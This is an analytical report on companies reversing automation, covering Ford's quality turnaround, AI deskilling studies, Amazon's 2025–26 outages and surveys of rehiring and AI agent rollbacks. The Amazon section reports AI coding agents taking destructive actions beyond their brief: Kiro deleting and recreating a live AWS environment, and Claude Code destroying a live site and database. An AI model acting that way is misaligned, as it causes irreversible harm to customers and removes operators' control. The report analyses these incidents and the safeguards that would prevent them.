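Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in the 2026 Initial Quality Study by the market research firm JD Power (2026), which surveyed 78,514 people who had bought or leased new cars. Ford had ranked tenth the year before, and 15th or 16th in 2023 (Ford's own article gives both ranks). Its owners reported 152 problems per 100 vehicles in the first 90 days, compared with 156 for second-placed Nissan.

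Part of the improvement was industry-wide. Ford's score improved by 41 problems per 100 vehicles, while the average for all brands improved by 17. If Ford would have matched the average improvement anyway, its own changes account for about 24 of the 41. The survey also covers much more than engineering faults. Cupholders contributed more to the industry's improvement than any other feature, because they were easier to reach and held more sizes of cup.

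Ford made several other changes around the time it added the veterans. It put engineering, manufacturing, supply and quality under Galhotra in 2023 and replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in these areas. It also involved suppliers earlier, and says launch problems fell by 30% in a year. Ford attributes its largest gain, in infotainment, to better software. A new 40-person software quality team and more than 100,000 AI-driven tests are a more plausible cause of that gain than the hardware veterans.

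The veterans' design reviews may have had little time to affect the 2026 result. When a review catches a fault in a drawing, customers benefit only once the car goes on sale, which can be years later. Ninety days is also too short to show whether parts wear out early. In JD Power's 2025 survey of three-year-old cars, Ford was still below average, though it and its luxury brand Lincoln had improved the most, according to ArcaMax.

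Galhotra said the veterans were "at the heart" of the turnaround, and they probably helped. But he and Poon spoke to reporters the day before a very favourable ranking came out, when a story about human experience made good publicity. Ford would have stronger evidence if it had introduced the reviews on some models before others and compared their defects.

### What experiments show about skill loss

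Ford lost expertise when experienced engineers left. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that workers who stay can also lose skills when they rely on automation, because they get less practice. Researchers have recently begun to measure this effect in people who use AI.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to point out possible growths in the bowel. It looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before the clinics adopted it and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

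This was an observational study with no comparison group of clinics that had never adopted AI, so other changes could explain some of the drop. The clinics became much busier, with examinations rising from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in about 25% of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided before the clinics adopted it. Perhaps the AI only partly made up for lost skill, but the later patients may also have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully.

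An experiment with programmers gives clearer evidence of cause, although it measured learning and not the loss of an existing skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 mostly junior programmers complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. In a quiz immediately afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The AI group finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

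Participants who asked the assistant to explain concepts scored much better than those who had it write the code. But participants chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may have both asked more questions and learned more.

We can learn very little about a car maker from the percentages in these studies, because a doctor looks for adenomas many times a week, while a design engineer may meet a particular fault once in several years. Neither study measured effects over a career or tested people who supervise others. The general finding is still relevant to Ford's junior engineers. If software checks every drawing before they do, they may never learn to find the faults it misses, and in 20 years Ford would have no new veterans to hire. The weekly reviews could prevent this if junior engineers have to look for faults before a veteran or the software points them out.

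### Counting missed faults and keeping enough experts

Before its experienced engineers left, Ford needed to know how many faults they caught that its software missed. It could have asked them to review a sample of designs without seeing the software's results. Suppose the software finds 40 real faults in the sample and the engineers find 30, with 20 found by both. The software has then missed 10 of the 30 faults the engineers found, which is a strong reason to keep the engineers.

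The two lists can also be used to estimate how many faults both the software and the engineers missed. If the software found two-thirds of the engineers' faults, it probably finds about two-thirds of all faults, so the 40 it found would imply a total of about 60. Together they found 50 different faults, which leaves about 10. The number missed is likely to be higher, because subtle faults are hard for both to find. Ford could set a threshold for the share of faults the software misses and, for example, keep every reviewer in an area until that share has stayed below 5% for a full product cycle.

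Ford already runs a similar check on its engines. It used to take one apart about every three months, but now does so daily, according to Guessing Headlights' *Ford Is Tearing Down Engines Every Day*. Wheelfront reports that Ford picks engines that have not failed. If a plant makes 1,000 engines a day and a fault affects every one, it could build about 90,000 faulty engines between quarterly checks, but only about 1,000 between daily ones. Daily teardowns are poor at finding rare faults. If one engine in 500 is faulty, they will take 500 days on average to reach one. Cameras that inspect every engine are better at finding rare faults, provided they have been trained to recognize them.

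Ford also needs a minimum number of experts in each area, because a company could employ 350 veterans and still have nobody who understands fuel injectors. It could require at least two employees for each expensive or safety-critical system who have worked on that kind of system through a full product cycle. If only two remained, managers could not cut jobs or offer exit packages in that area until a third had qualified. Ford cannot stop people from retiring, so it would have to start training their successors years ahead. At $200,000 each, two experts for each of 50 systems would cost $20 million a year, less than 4% of the estimated cost of the fuel injector recall.

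## Amazon, 2025 and 2026: AI tools and changes to live systems

Amazon's engineers change live systems, so a mistake can reach customers the same day, whereas a weak design at Ford could go unnoticed for years until customers brought their cars in for repair. The Financial Times reported that in December 2025 an AI agent deleted the environment behind a service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week.

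AI played different parts in the two episodes, though news coverage often merges them. In December, the agent reportedly made the damaging change itself. In March, the only AI involvement Amazon admits is bad advice to one engineer, and the worst outage had no reported connection with AI.

### The December interruption

Kiro is Amazon's AI coding agent, which can change running systems as well as write code. According to the Financial Times, engineers allowed Kiro in mid-December to make certain changes to a system that customers use. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers, settings and other parts the service runs on. The resulting interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper based its account on four people familiar with the incident, and The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises it.

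The service was AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS. In its reply, Amazon called the interruption brief and said it affected one of 39 geographic regions and led to no customer inquiries. The region was in mainland China. AWS's computing, storage and database services kept working, so Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* (2026) exaggerates in reporting that Kiro "took down AWS for 13 hours".

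AWS had a much larger outage that October, but Hall (2026) points out in *AI code quality* that its published cause was a defect in ordinary automation, not AI-written code. A timing error in the software that manages network addresses erased the regional address of DynamoDB, an AWS database service, and the disruption spread from there.

Amazon blamed the December interruption on "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It said that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless the user changes this setting. Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, so it was "a coincidence that AI tools were involved".

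Amazon and the Financial Times also disagree about whether there was a second incident. Several employees told the newspaper that Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI coding tools, had contributed to one. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon says it is "entirely false" that a second event affected AWS. However, GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report* notes that, according to the newspaper, Amazon had acknowledged a second incident. Amazon had said the incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", so the disagreement may be about what counts as affecting AWS.

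### An agent with its user's permissions

The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave the tools that engineer's permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS normally required.

AWS relied on the assumption that anyone with excess permissions would be as reluctant to use them as an experienced engineer. An engineer who is allowed to delete a live environment knows that customers depend on it and is unlikely to delete it to fix a small fault. Deleting and rebuilding is often a good repair on a test system, though, and an agent that misses the difference may choose the same repair on a live one.

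Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment. But if the Financial Times is right about how Kiro chose its repair, the tool's involvement was more than a coincidence. Either narrower permissions or a more cautious choice of repair would have prevented the deletion.

*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes a similar accident involving an engineer working alone. Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the agent mistook the live site for duplicates it could safely remove. It destroyed the network, the services and a database holding years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support, and later wrote that letting the agent make and execute changes from start to finish had removed the safety checks.

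In both accidents, a single action caused most of the damage. An environment that can be deleted in moments can take many hours to rebuild, so even an immediate alarm would have come too late to prevent the interruption. Preventing such an interruption requires a control that blocks the deletion.

Asking a person to approve everything the agent does is a poor way to achieve this. *Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Fails* (Hembree, 2026) reports that Amazon's top security engineer thinks human approval breaks down under repetition, because someone who has clicked "yes" 200 times that morning is likely to click it again.

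The Kiro team has since described a more selective approach for an agent that investigates alarms. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) reports that 96.9% of the agent's actions only read information. The team can hold the rest, about 31 in every 1,000, for approval. The agent can also shorten stopping time. When an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, the agent put a diagnosis on the ticket in under 14 minutes and left the on-call engineer to decide what to do.

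### Four incidents in a week

The March incidents affected Amazon's shop, and Amazon says AWS was not involved. Business Insider obtained internal documents with figures for two of the four incidents. NDTV and Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* repeat those figures.

| | 2 March | 5 March |
|---|---|---|
| What customers saw | Wrong delivery times at checkout | No checkout, prices or account details |
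| Reported lost orders | 120,000 | 6.3 million |
| Reported cause | Partly Amazon's AI coding assistant Q | A change that skipped the formal documentation and approval process |

The outage on 5 March lasted about six hours, so Amazon lost an average of about 17,500 orders a minute. AllMind's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, a summary of the Business Insider article, puts the drop in North American orders at 99%. The number of lost orders overstates lost sales, because some customers who couldn't check out probably came back later.

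The incident linked to AI accounts for less than 2% of the orders lost in these two outages. The other outage resembles Knight Capital's faulty deployment, in which one person's mistake reached the live system without a second check. According to an extract in Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, Amazon traced some of its recent failures to two-person authorisation that was missing or bypassed by staff. In some cases, engineers needed hours to repair corrupted data.

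### The dispute over AI's role

Amazon's retail technology managers discussed the outages at their weekly meeting on 10 March. An internal document prepared for the meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as one factor in a "trend of incidents" going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) covers this reporting and Amazon's reply.

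Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the shop's technology, told staff that the site's availability had "not been good recently". He also acknowledged that best practices and safeguards for generative AI were "not yet fully established", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Amazon calls engineers to address issues caused by use of AI tools*.

Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. This was Amazon's second public correction of the Financial Times in three weeks (Quinn, 2026, *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*).

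Much of the internal document is compatible with Amazon's reply, because a change can be "AI-assisted" if an engineer asked an agent for advice and then made the change by hand. Amazon's reply is also about outages in one week, whereas the document described a trend over several months, so the reply doesn't rule out a larger role for AI in the earlier incidents. The deletion is harder to interpret, since staff may have corrected a mistaken draft or removed an embarrassing finding.

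The outdated wiki is an example of a failed assumption. An engineer who opens an old page can see when it was last edited, and a colleague might say that nobody works that way any more. An agent's summary can omit both clues and make the advice sound current. Amazon has updated its guidance, but no company keeps every page up to date. Amazon also said that its systems had allowed the engineer's error "to have broader impact than it should have". Engineers call the extent of a change's impact its "blast radius", and limiting it helps whether the bad advice comes from an agent or a colleague.

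Accounts also differ on what Amazon did next. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon denies this, but Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* later presented extra senior reviews as fact. Amazon's denial of a rule about AI could be true even if the company made its reviews stricter, because the "code safety reset" that Business Insider reported applies to changes in the most important retail systems, whether or not an engineer used AI to write them.

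### When changes outnumber reviewers

Amazon's review process, like that of most software companies, dates from when engineers wrote code by hand. Writing a change usually took longer than reviewing it, so a team's engineers could check each other's work. AI tools make writing code much faster, but a person still needs time to understand it.

Suppose a department makes 100 changes a day and its reviewers can handle 110. AI tools then raise output to 150, so 40 changes a day must either wait or go live unreviewed. If they wait, the queue reaches 800 after 20 working days, which is more than seven days' work for the reviewers. Only 110 changes a day go live, 10% more than before, although the tools raised output by 50%.

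If the 40 changes go live unreviewed, the department gets the full increase but has more failures. If 2% of reviewed changes and 5% of unreviewed ones cause a failure, the number of failures rises from two a day to 4.2, even though the AI's code is no worse than the engineers' own.

Reviewers could also approve all 150 changes by spending 27% less time on each. Managers would find this hardest to notice, because their records would show that every change had a review. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so much that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether".

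David Loker of CodeRabbit, a code review company, described a change that looked valid and might have passed a quick review, but would have crashed the database because it rested on a wrong assumption about the company's own system. Catching such a fault takes time and experience, and senior developers are already busy repairing AI output. In a July 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly, nearly 30% of senior developers said that fixing AI output used up most of the time they had saved, compared with 17% of junior developers.

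The gap could become much wider. The headline of *One engineer, 50 agents* (Doerrfeld, 2026) describes work on AWS's Kiro team, where a director says agents shift engineers' attention towards planning and design. If each of the 50 agents finished two changes a day, an engineer who spent a full eight-hour day on review would have under five minutes for each change.

### The effect of the job cuts

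Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Engineers quoted in the Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* linked the cuts to a rise in the number of urgent incidents they had to handle each day.

A small loss of reviewers can matter a lot when they are already overloaded. If the department in the example lost 10% of its reviewers, it could handle 99 changes a day, and the daily excess would rise by more than a quarter, from 40 to 51. The cuts may also have removed people who knew which wiki pages were out of date.

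However, the cuts in October and January can't have started the trend, because according to the internal document, it began in the third quarter of 2025. Most of the people who left in October were middle managers, and the published totals don't show how many reviewers left. The cuts could have made the problem worse, but the evidence for this is mainly the engineers' impression.

It is unclear how much Amazon was counting on AI to replace the people it dismissed. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote in June 2025 that efficiency gains from AI would reduce the number of employees the company needed. He attributed the October cuts to culture, while a separate company memo cited "transformative technology".

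### Do AI coding tools make software less stable?

Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Broader research gives some reason to doubt this, although most of it cannot separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the teams using them.

The best-known evidence comes from DORA, a Google research programme that surveys people who build software. Encore's *State of AI Native Delivery 2026* (2026) cites DORA's 2024 estimate that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% decrease in delivery throughput (roughly how much a team delivers) and a 7.2% decrease in delivery stability (how reliably its changes work once they are live). In 2025, AI adoption was associated with higher throughput but still with lower stability.

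Google's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) is based on a global survey run from 13 June to 21 July 2025 and on qualitative data. More than 80% of respondents believed AI had made them more productive, while 30% had little or no trust in the code it produced. According to the report's summary, 95% relied on AI, but TechTarget gives the figure as 90%, up from 76% a year earlier.

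A survey like this can show that AI use and instability are correlated, but not that one causes the other. Teams under pressure to deliver quickly may both adopt more AI and test less. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that he expected speed to improve before stability, since there is always pressure to move faster. DORA describes AI as an amplifier of the system around it. If that is right, a team with spare reviewers would mostly get faster with AI, while an overloaded team would have more failures.

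DORA's 2026 report on the financial return from AI includes a model in which the change failure rate, the share of changes that cause a failure once they are live, rises from 5% to 6% after AI adoption. If a team also went from 100 changes a day to 150, its failures would rise from 5 a day to 9. The extra volume alone would account for 2.5 of the four additional failures.

7ynk3r (2026), in *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game*, a blog post about the report, also gives two much more alarming figures. Incidents per pull request (a proposed code change that a colleague can review) rose by 242%, and monthly incidents rose by nearly 60%. Both figures can't be true of the same teams over the same period unless the number of pull requests fell by more than half, and AI tools are supposed to increase that number. The figures probably come from different samples or kinds of average, so it would be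 a mistake to combine them.

Studies of the code itself find more faults in AI output, but they don't measure outages. Nolan cites CodeRabbit's analysis of 470 open-source pull requests, in which AI-authored code had about 1.7 times as many issues as human code. The security firm Apiiro found roughly ten times as many security issues in code from developers who used AI. Both companies sell products that find such problems, so they have an interest in the result. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that human reviewers would have rejected half of the AI solutions that passed a prominent coding test, so automated tests would have been a poor substitute for those reviewers.

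Most of this evidence concerns tools from 2025 or earlier, and AI models have improved a lot since then. It supports the claim that AI tools increase the number of failures by increasing the number of changes, but the evidence that each change is more likely to fail is weaker. Amazon's statement could therefore be true even if AI has led to more outages by increasing the number of changes.

### Peer review and "controlled friction"

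After the December interruption, AWS required peer review for access to production (the live systems customers use) and gave staff more training. A second person who saw that Kiro was about to delete a live environment would probably have objected. The Decoder says that adding these safeguards afterwards doesn't fit well with blaming user error. But Amazon could reasonably add a second check even if the mistake was entirely the engineer's.

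In March, Treadwell announced temporary measures to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shop. According to Business Insider's documents, they lasted 90 days and covered about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which directly affect customers. For each change, engineers had to get two reviewers, record the change in an internal approval tool, and use an automated system that enforces Amazon's central reliability rules. Particle.news' *Amazon Imposes 90-Day Code Safety Reset After Retail Outages* also lists audits by executives.

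If every change needed two reviewers, the reviewers in the earlier example could check only 55 changes a day instead of 110. If the department kept producing 150 a day, almost two-thirds would have to wait. Amazon limited the extra work by applying the measures only to its most important systems and only for three months. If that period began with the meeting on 10 March, it ended in early June.

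The change that caused the outage on 5 March had skipped an existing process, so a stricter rule would not have prevented the outage if engineers could skip that too. The software that puts changes live would have had to block any change without a recorded approval. Treadwell promised longer-term safeguards of this "deterministic" kind, which apply a fixed rule every time, and "agentic" ones, in which AI agents check changes. Agents can keep up with any number of changes, but an agent that relies on the same outdated wiki as the engineer may approve the same mistake.

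### Rewarding results instead of AI use

Amazon also set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. An internal leaderboard called Kirorank scored staff on their activity on Kiro, and some of them ran agents on pointless tasks to climb the ranking. Staff called this "tokenmaxxing", after tokens, the small pieces of text that companies count to measure AI use. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) reports that Amazon shut the leaderboard down and said it had never been a formal or approved tool.

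On 27 October 2026 Amazon published a memo to its engineers about a revised guideline for their role. The memo, in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), says it is best to judge engineers by long-term results for customers, the business and their teams. It calls measures such as token use and the number of code changes "deeply flawed". *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing and tells engineers to use their judgment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Amazon considers it "a finding, not a failing" when AI doesn't help engineers with their work, and says they should document why.

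The new guidance is only a partial change. The memo says that the flawed measures still correlate well with the outputs that matter and that people who are not adopting AI or increasing their output are falling behind. It asks managers to find out why the teams that use AI least use it so little, and to check that the teams that use it most deliver correspondingly more. It doesn't say whether AI use counts in performance reviews, so a cautious engineer may well assume that it does. Amazon also still values speed. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*, reports that an AWS team took a new AI model from concept to public release in less than a week.

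Managers can learn little about stability from a correlation between AI use and output. The department that let 40 changes a day go live unreviewed delivered 50% more and had more than twice as many failures, yet it would look excellent on both AI use and output. Loker similarly argues that companies can easily measure an increase in throughput but not what happens afterwards. Amazon could make its measure of output more useful by leaving out any change that engineers had to undo or repair within, say, 30 days. Managers would have to wait a month for the figures, but a team could no longer improve its score by skipping review.

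## How common reversals are

The six cases were selected because they are failures, and news coverage also overrepresents failures. Suppose 1,000 firms automate a department and 50 fail badly. If journalists write about 40% of the failures and 1% of the successes, they will cover 20 failures and about ten successes. Readers will see about two failures for every success, although 95% of the firms succeeded.

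KSL's *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts*, an Associated Press article from October 2026, says it is unclear how common reversals are. Lucy Beaumont of SHL, a company that sells employment tests, points out in the article that firms don't always announce a reversal, perhaps because their shareholders liked the original cuts.

Surveys, which can include firms that never made the news, suggest that firms fairly often undo part of an automation. They do not show how often this is as expensive as it was for Knight Capital or Zillow. Most of the surveys' sponsors sell products or advice that look more valuable when AI projects go badly.

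### Regret over job cuts

*Human-first, machine enhanced* (2025), a report by the workforce planning software company Orgvue, is based on an online survey of 1,163 business leaders that a research firm ran in February and March 2025. Most of the leaders worked at organisations with more than 2,000 employees. Of the whole sample, 39% (about 450 people) said they had made people redundant because of AI, and 55% of that group said they had made the wrong decision about those redundancies. The leaders with regrets were therefore about 21% of the sample, though the result is widely quoted as 55% of business leaders regretting replacing staff with AI.

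Leaders can regret redundancies without reversing them, and Orgvue gives no figure for rehiring. They may regret cutting too many jobs, choosing the wrong people or acting too early. In the report's text, 48% of US leaders and 34% of UK leaders had made redundancies, but a chart shows 46% and 32%. The chart is probably right, because its figures average to the overall 39% and those in the text do not.

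Careerminds, which helps employers manage redundancies, worded its question differently and got a much milder answer. Of the HR leaders it surveyed, 12.3% said the layoffs had caused more problems than they solved, and another 66.1% said automation had successfully replaced some but not all of the roles. Both surveys could be accurate, because a manager who replaced ten people and then needed two back could tell Orgvue the decision was wrong and tell Careerminds it had partly worked.

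### Restored roles

Robert Half, a staffing firm, asked directly about rehiring but has published the result in two incompatible forms. *The AI hiring paradox* reports that 3 in 10 employers eliminated positions after implementing AI and later added them back. *Navigating the AI era* reports that 32% of employers that had eliminated positions later added them back. Among 1,000 employers, the first version would mean 300 reversals. The second would mean about 125 if 39% had cut jobs, as in Orgvue's sample.

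The narrower version is probably correct, because it matches both Hong's (2026) account in *'AI rebounding'* and the wording of a Canadian survey by the same firm. Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course* reports that 34% of hiring managers who had eliminated positions after implementing AI later had to restore them or add very similar ones.

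Some of this rehiring doesn't mean that the AI failed. In the American survey, where managers could give several reasons, 39% of those who had restored roles cited higher business demand, and 40% said the jobs needed knowledge or context that AI couldn't replace. A firm that replaces ten employees with software, then wins new customers and hires ten people, may have been right about the software. In Canada, 37% said that their teams had not fully or consistently adopted the AI tools, so those tools may never have been properly tested.

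Careerminds found far more rehiring than Robert Half. *AI rebounding will cost more* (Tilo, 2026) reports that 32.7% of organisations that had made AI-led layoffs had already rehired for 25% to 50% of the roles, and another 35.6% for more than half. Together that is 68%, about twice Robert Half's share. One possible reason is that HR leaders see hiring across a whole organisation, while a hiring manager may know only one department. Still, such a large difference on such a similar question is a good reason not to rely on either number.

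### Job cuts and returns

Gartner (2026), which sells research and advice to executives, surveyed 350 executives in the third quarter of 2025. All worked at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion that were piloting or using AI agents or similar automation. About 80% reported workforce reductions, and the rate was nearly the same among firms with high returns as among those with modest or negative ones.

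Gartner concluded that layoffs don't create returns. But if firms with high and low returns cut staff at the same rate, keeping staff didn't create returns either. Suppose half of the 350 firms had high returns, and 80% of each half cut staff. Then half of the firms that cut staff had high returns (140 of 280), and so did half of those that didn't (35 of 70). Gartner's finding is evidence against cutting jobs as a shortcut to profit, but it can't show how many firms later reversed the cuts.

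Gartner has also made two forecasts about rehiring, which are easy to mistake for survey results. In February, Gartner (2026) predicted that half of the companies that attributed headcount cuts to AI would rehire for similar work by 2027, under different job titles. It added that broader economic conditions had influenced most of the recent cuts. In September, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2029 employers would need to rehire 30% of the employees they had laid off because of AI. The February figure is a share of companies rather than of laid-off employees, so it could prove correct even if each company that rehired took back only one former employee in 20.

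### The SHL survey

The most surprising result comes from SHL's October 2026 survey. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026), a research firm questioned 2,036 employed adults online in June and July, 1,029 in the US and 1,007 in the UK. Of the Americans, 19.1% said their employer had replaced them with AI and later asked them to return, as did 13% of the British respondents. The headline of Hong's article presents the American figure as a share of workers replaced by AI, which would be far fewer people than 19.1% of all the Americans surveyed.

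The actual result is too large to believe. The US has roughly 160 million workers, and 19.1% of them is about 30 million. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 176,000 job cuts that American employers attributed to AI in 2025 and the first ten months of 2026. The firm counts only announced cuts, so the true number is higher. But even if employers had asked back every worker they cut, that number would have to be more than 170 times as high to reach 30 million.

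Gallup's results make the SHL figure even harder to accept. In February 2026, Gallup asked laid-off workers to explain in their own words why they had lost their jobs, and only 1% named AI or automation as the main reason, according to 4 Corner Resources. Employers don't always give the real reason, but they are unlikely to have hidden it from nearly everyone. Some of SHL's respondents may have counted a lost task or a changed role as being replaced, and others may have answered carelessly.

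SHL also asked what would bring workers back. Of the returning workers, 51% wanted a substantial pay rise and 42% wanted guarantees about job security. If they meant it, a firm that rehires the same people will pay more than it saved on their wages, which adds to the cost of the reversal.

### What payroll records show

Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025) reports that 142 companies rehired about 5.3% of the people they had laid off. The figure comes from an analysis of payroll records for 2.4 million employees by Visier, a company that sells workforce analytics. The data run from 2018 to 2024 and count people who returned within 15 months, according to Briefly's *Here are the workers who are most likely to 'boomerang' back*. Visier's *Layoff Boomerangs* emphasises that the figure reflects actual rehiring and not the answers of HR leaders, which would depend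 on what they remember and choose to say.

The data don't fully support the Axios headline. The rehire rate had been fairly stable since 2018, and Visier's researcher said it was hard to tell why it had risen a little. Most of the period came before firms began blaming AI for layoffs, so the 5.3% is more useful as a baseline for how often employers rehire people after any layoff. If a firm lays off 1,000 people because of AI and rehires 50 of them, that is about normal. Gartner's forecast of 30% would be almost six times the baseline.

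Visier's method misses some reversals because a firm that restores a job may hire a different person to do it. A better study would count how many eliminated jobs firms filled again within, say, three years, whether or not they rehired the same person. It could compare firms that cut jobs because of AI with similar firms that cut them for other reasons.

### Rollbacks of AI agents

Sinch, which sells messaging and calling services to businesses, surveyed 2,527 decision-makers in ten countries for *The AI Production Paradox* (2026). Of these, 62% said their organisation had an AI agent communicating with customers, and 74% of that group had rolled one back or shut one down. That is about 46% of all respondents.

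Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) gives the question as whether a deployed agent had "ever been rolled back or shut down due to a governance failure". This is so broad that a firm would answer yes whether it returned to the previous version for an hour or abandoned its agent for good. About 31% of organisations cited a leak of personal or other data as the reason, 21% cited a false answer or a risk to the brand, and 17% cited being unable to audit what the agent had done.

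Many of these rollbacks were probably temporary or partial. Sinch's 74% appears to cover only organisations that still had an AI agent live when they answered, so most of those that had withdrawn one had either restored it or kept others running. Even a short withdrawal can cause problems if the firm lacks fallback capacity. The most common consequence of a failure, named by 35%, was a surge of work for human agents.

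Technical leaders were more likely than business leaders to report a rollback (77% against 69%). If both groups were describing similar organisations, some business leaders didn't know that their firm had withdrawn an agent. Those leaders may also be slow to learn of a fault that only they have the authority to act on.

Sinch, which sells communications infrastructure, argues that satisfaction with that infrastructure is the best predictor of success with AI. Its evidence is a correlation of 0.52 between that satisfaction and confidence in deploying AI. But Sinch also found that confident organisations had rollbacks about as often as others, so the correlation doesn't show that better infrastructure prevents failures.

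### Why better governance might mean more rollbacks

Among organisations that described their guardrails as fully mature, 81% had rolled back or shut down an agent, compared with 74% overall. Daniel Morris, Sinch's chief product officer, takes this as a sign that governance isn't fixing the problem. Elsewhere, Sinch favours a more positive explanation, that firms with better monitoring find faults that others miss.

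Better detection could easily produce a gap of this size. In the invented example below, firms roll back an agent whenever they find a serious fault in it.

| Agents with a serious fault | Faults the firm finds | Agents rolled back |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 81% |
| 90% | 80% | 72% |
| 80% | 90% | 72% |

A higher rollback rate can mean that a firm finds more of the faults in its agents or that it has more faulty agents, and the rate alone can't distinguish the two. In the top two rows, the agents are equally faulty, but one firm finds more of the faults and so has more rollbacks. Its customers are safer, because only 9% of its agents are running with an undetected fault, compared with 18% at the other firm. The top and bottom rows have the same gap in rollback rates, but those two firms are equally good at finding faults, and the one with more rollbacks has more faulty agents.

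Mature firms could have more faults because they trust their guardrails enough to give agents riskier work. They may also run more agents. If each agent has a 35% chance of ever needing a rollback, a firm with three agents has a 73% chance of at least one, and a firm with four has an 82% chance. One extra agent would be enough to explain the whole difference. Sinch found that financial firms with more mature guardrails were also further along in deploying AI, which fits this explanation.

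Failures could also have come before the better guardrails, since an embarrassing leak gives a firm a strong reason to build them. Some mature firms may have strict stop thresholds and withdraw agents over faults that others would tolerate. Respondents also rated their own firms as "fully mature", so the group probably includes some that overestimate their control.

Sinch could test its explanation by measuring how long each fault lasted and how many customers it affected. If mature firms monitor better, their faults should end sooner. A firm that withdraws five agents, each within an hour of a fault, may lose much less than one that leaves a single faulty agent running for three months.

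### Automation that lasted

Firms have less reason to publicise automation that works as planned, but the surveys contain some evidence of it. In the Careerminds survey, 21.4% said that AI had fully replaced the roles with no operational problems. In Robert Half's survey, 32% of managers had restored roles after cutting them, so about two-thirds had not done so by then. Klarna's customer service assistant is still running, although the company often appears in lists of reversals.

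Automation can fail even when the firm doesn't restore the role it cut. The firm may have cut the role too recently to recognise what it lost, which took Ford years, or it may have decided to accept worse service.

Many firms have nothing to reverse because they never made the cuts. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026) reports that 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount, but only 14% reported a reduction a year later. Two-thirds reported little or no change. If 32% of the organisations that made cuts later restored some jobs, the rate Robert Half found, fewer than 5% of all organisations would have done both. This estimate is rough because it combines two different samples, but it is far lower than headlines suggest. The share could rise quickly, because 39% of McKinsey's respondents expected cuts in the following year.

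### IBM, Starbucks and McDonald's

The facts in Quartz's article don't support its listing of IBM among firms that have reversed AI-driven job cuts. IBM's AI system for human resources handled about 94% of requests, and people dealt with the rest, some of which involved ethical judgement. IBM later announced plans to triple its entry-level hiring in the US in 2026, across all its business units. Its head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, said that without new recruits the company would have no pipeline of staff in three to five years. IBM was trying to avoid a future shortage of experienced staff, and nothing in the article suggests that it withdrew the system or rehired the people whose work the system had taken over.

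Starbucks reversed an automation that hadn't replaced employees. In 2025 it introduced AI stock counting in its North American coffee shops. Staff pointed a tablet at the shelves, and the software counted items such as milk and syrup. The company withdrew the tool in May 2026. Its errors may have been a daily nuisance, since a wrong count can leave a shop with too little milk or too much. But the staff were still there and could count the stock by hand, so Starbucks didn't have to rehire anyone.

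McDonald's made a weaker kind of reversal when it ended a trial. Starting in 2021, it tested IBM's automated voice ordering at more than 100 US drive-throughs, about 1% of its American restaurants. Customers posted videos of absurd mistakes in their orders, and in June 2024 McDonald's told its franchisees that it would switch the system off by late July. It still expected to use voice ordering in the future and planned to look at other options. The trial was long, but nearly all of its restaurants had kept taking orders in the usual way, so if this counts as a failed automation, it also counts as a staged rollout that worked.

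## Controls that would have caught the problem earlier

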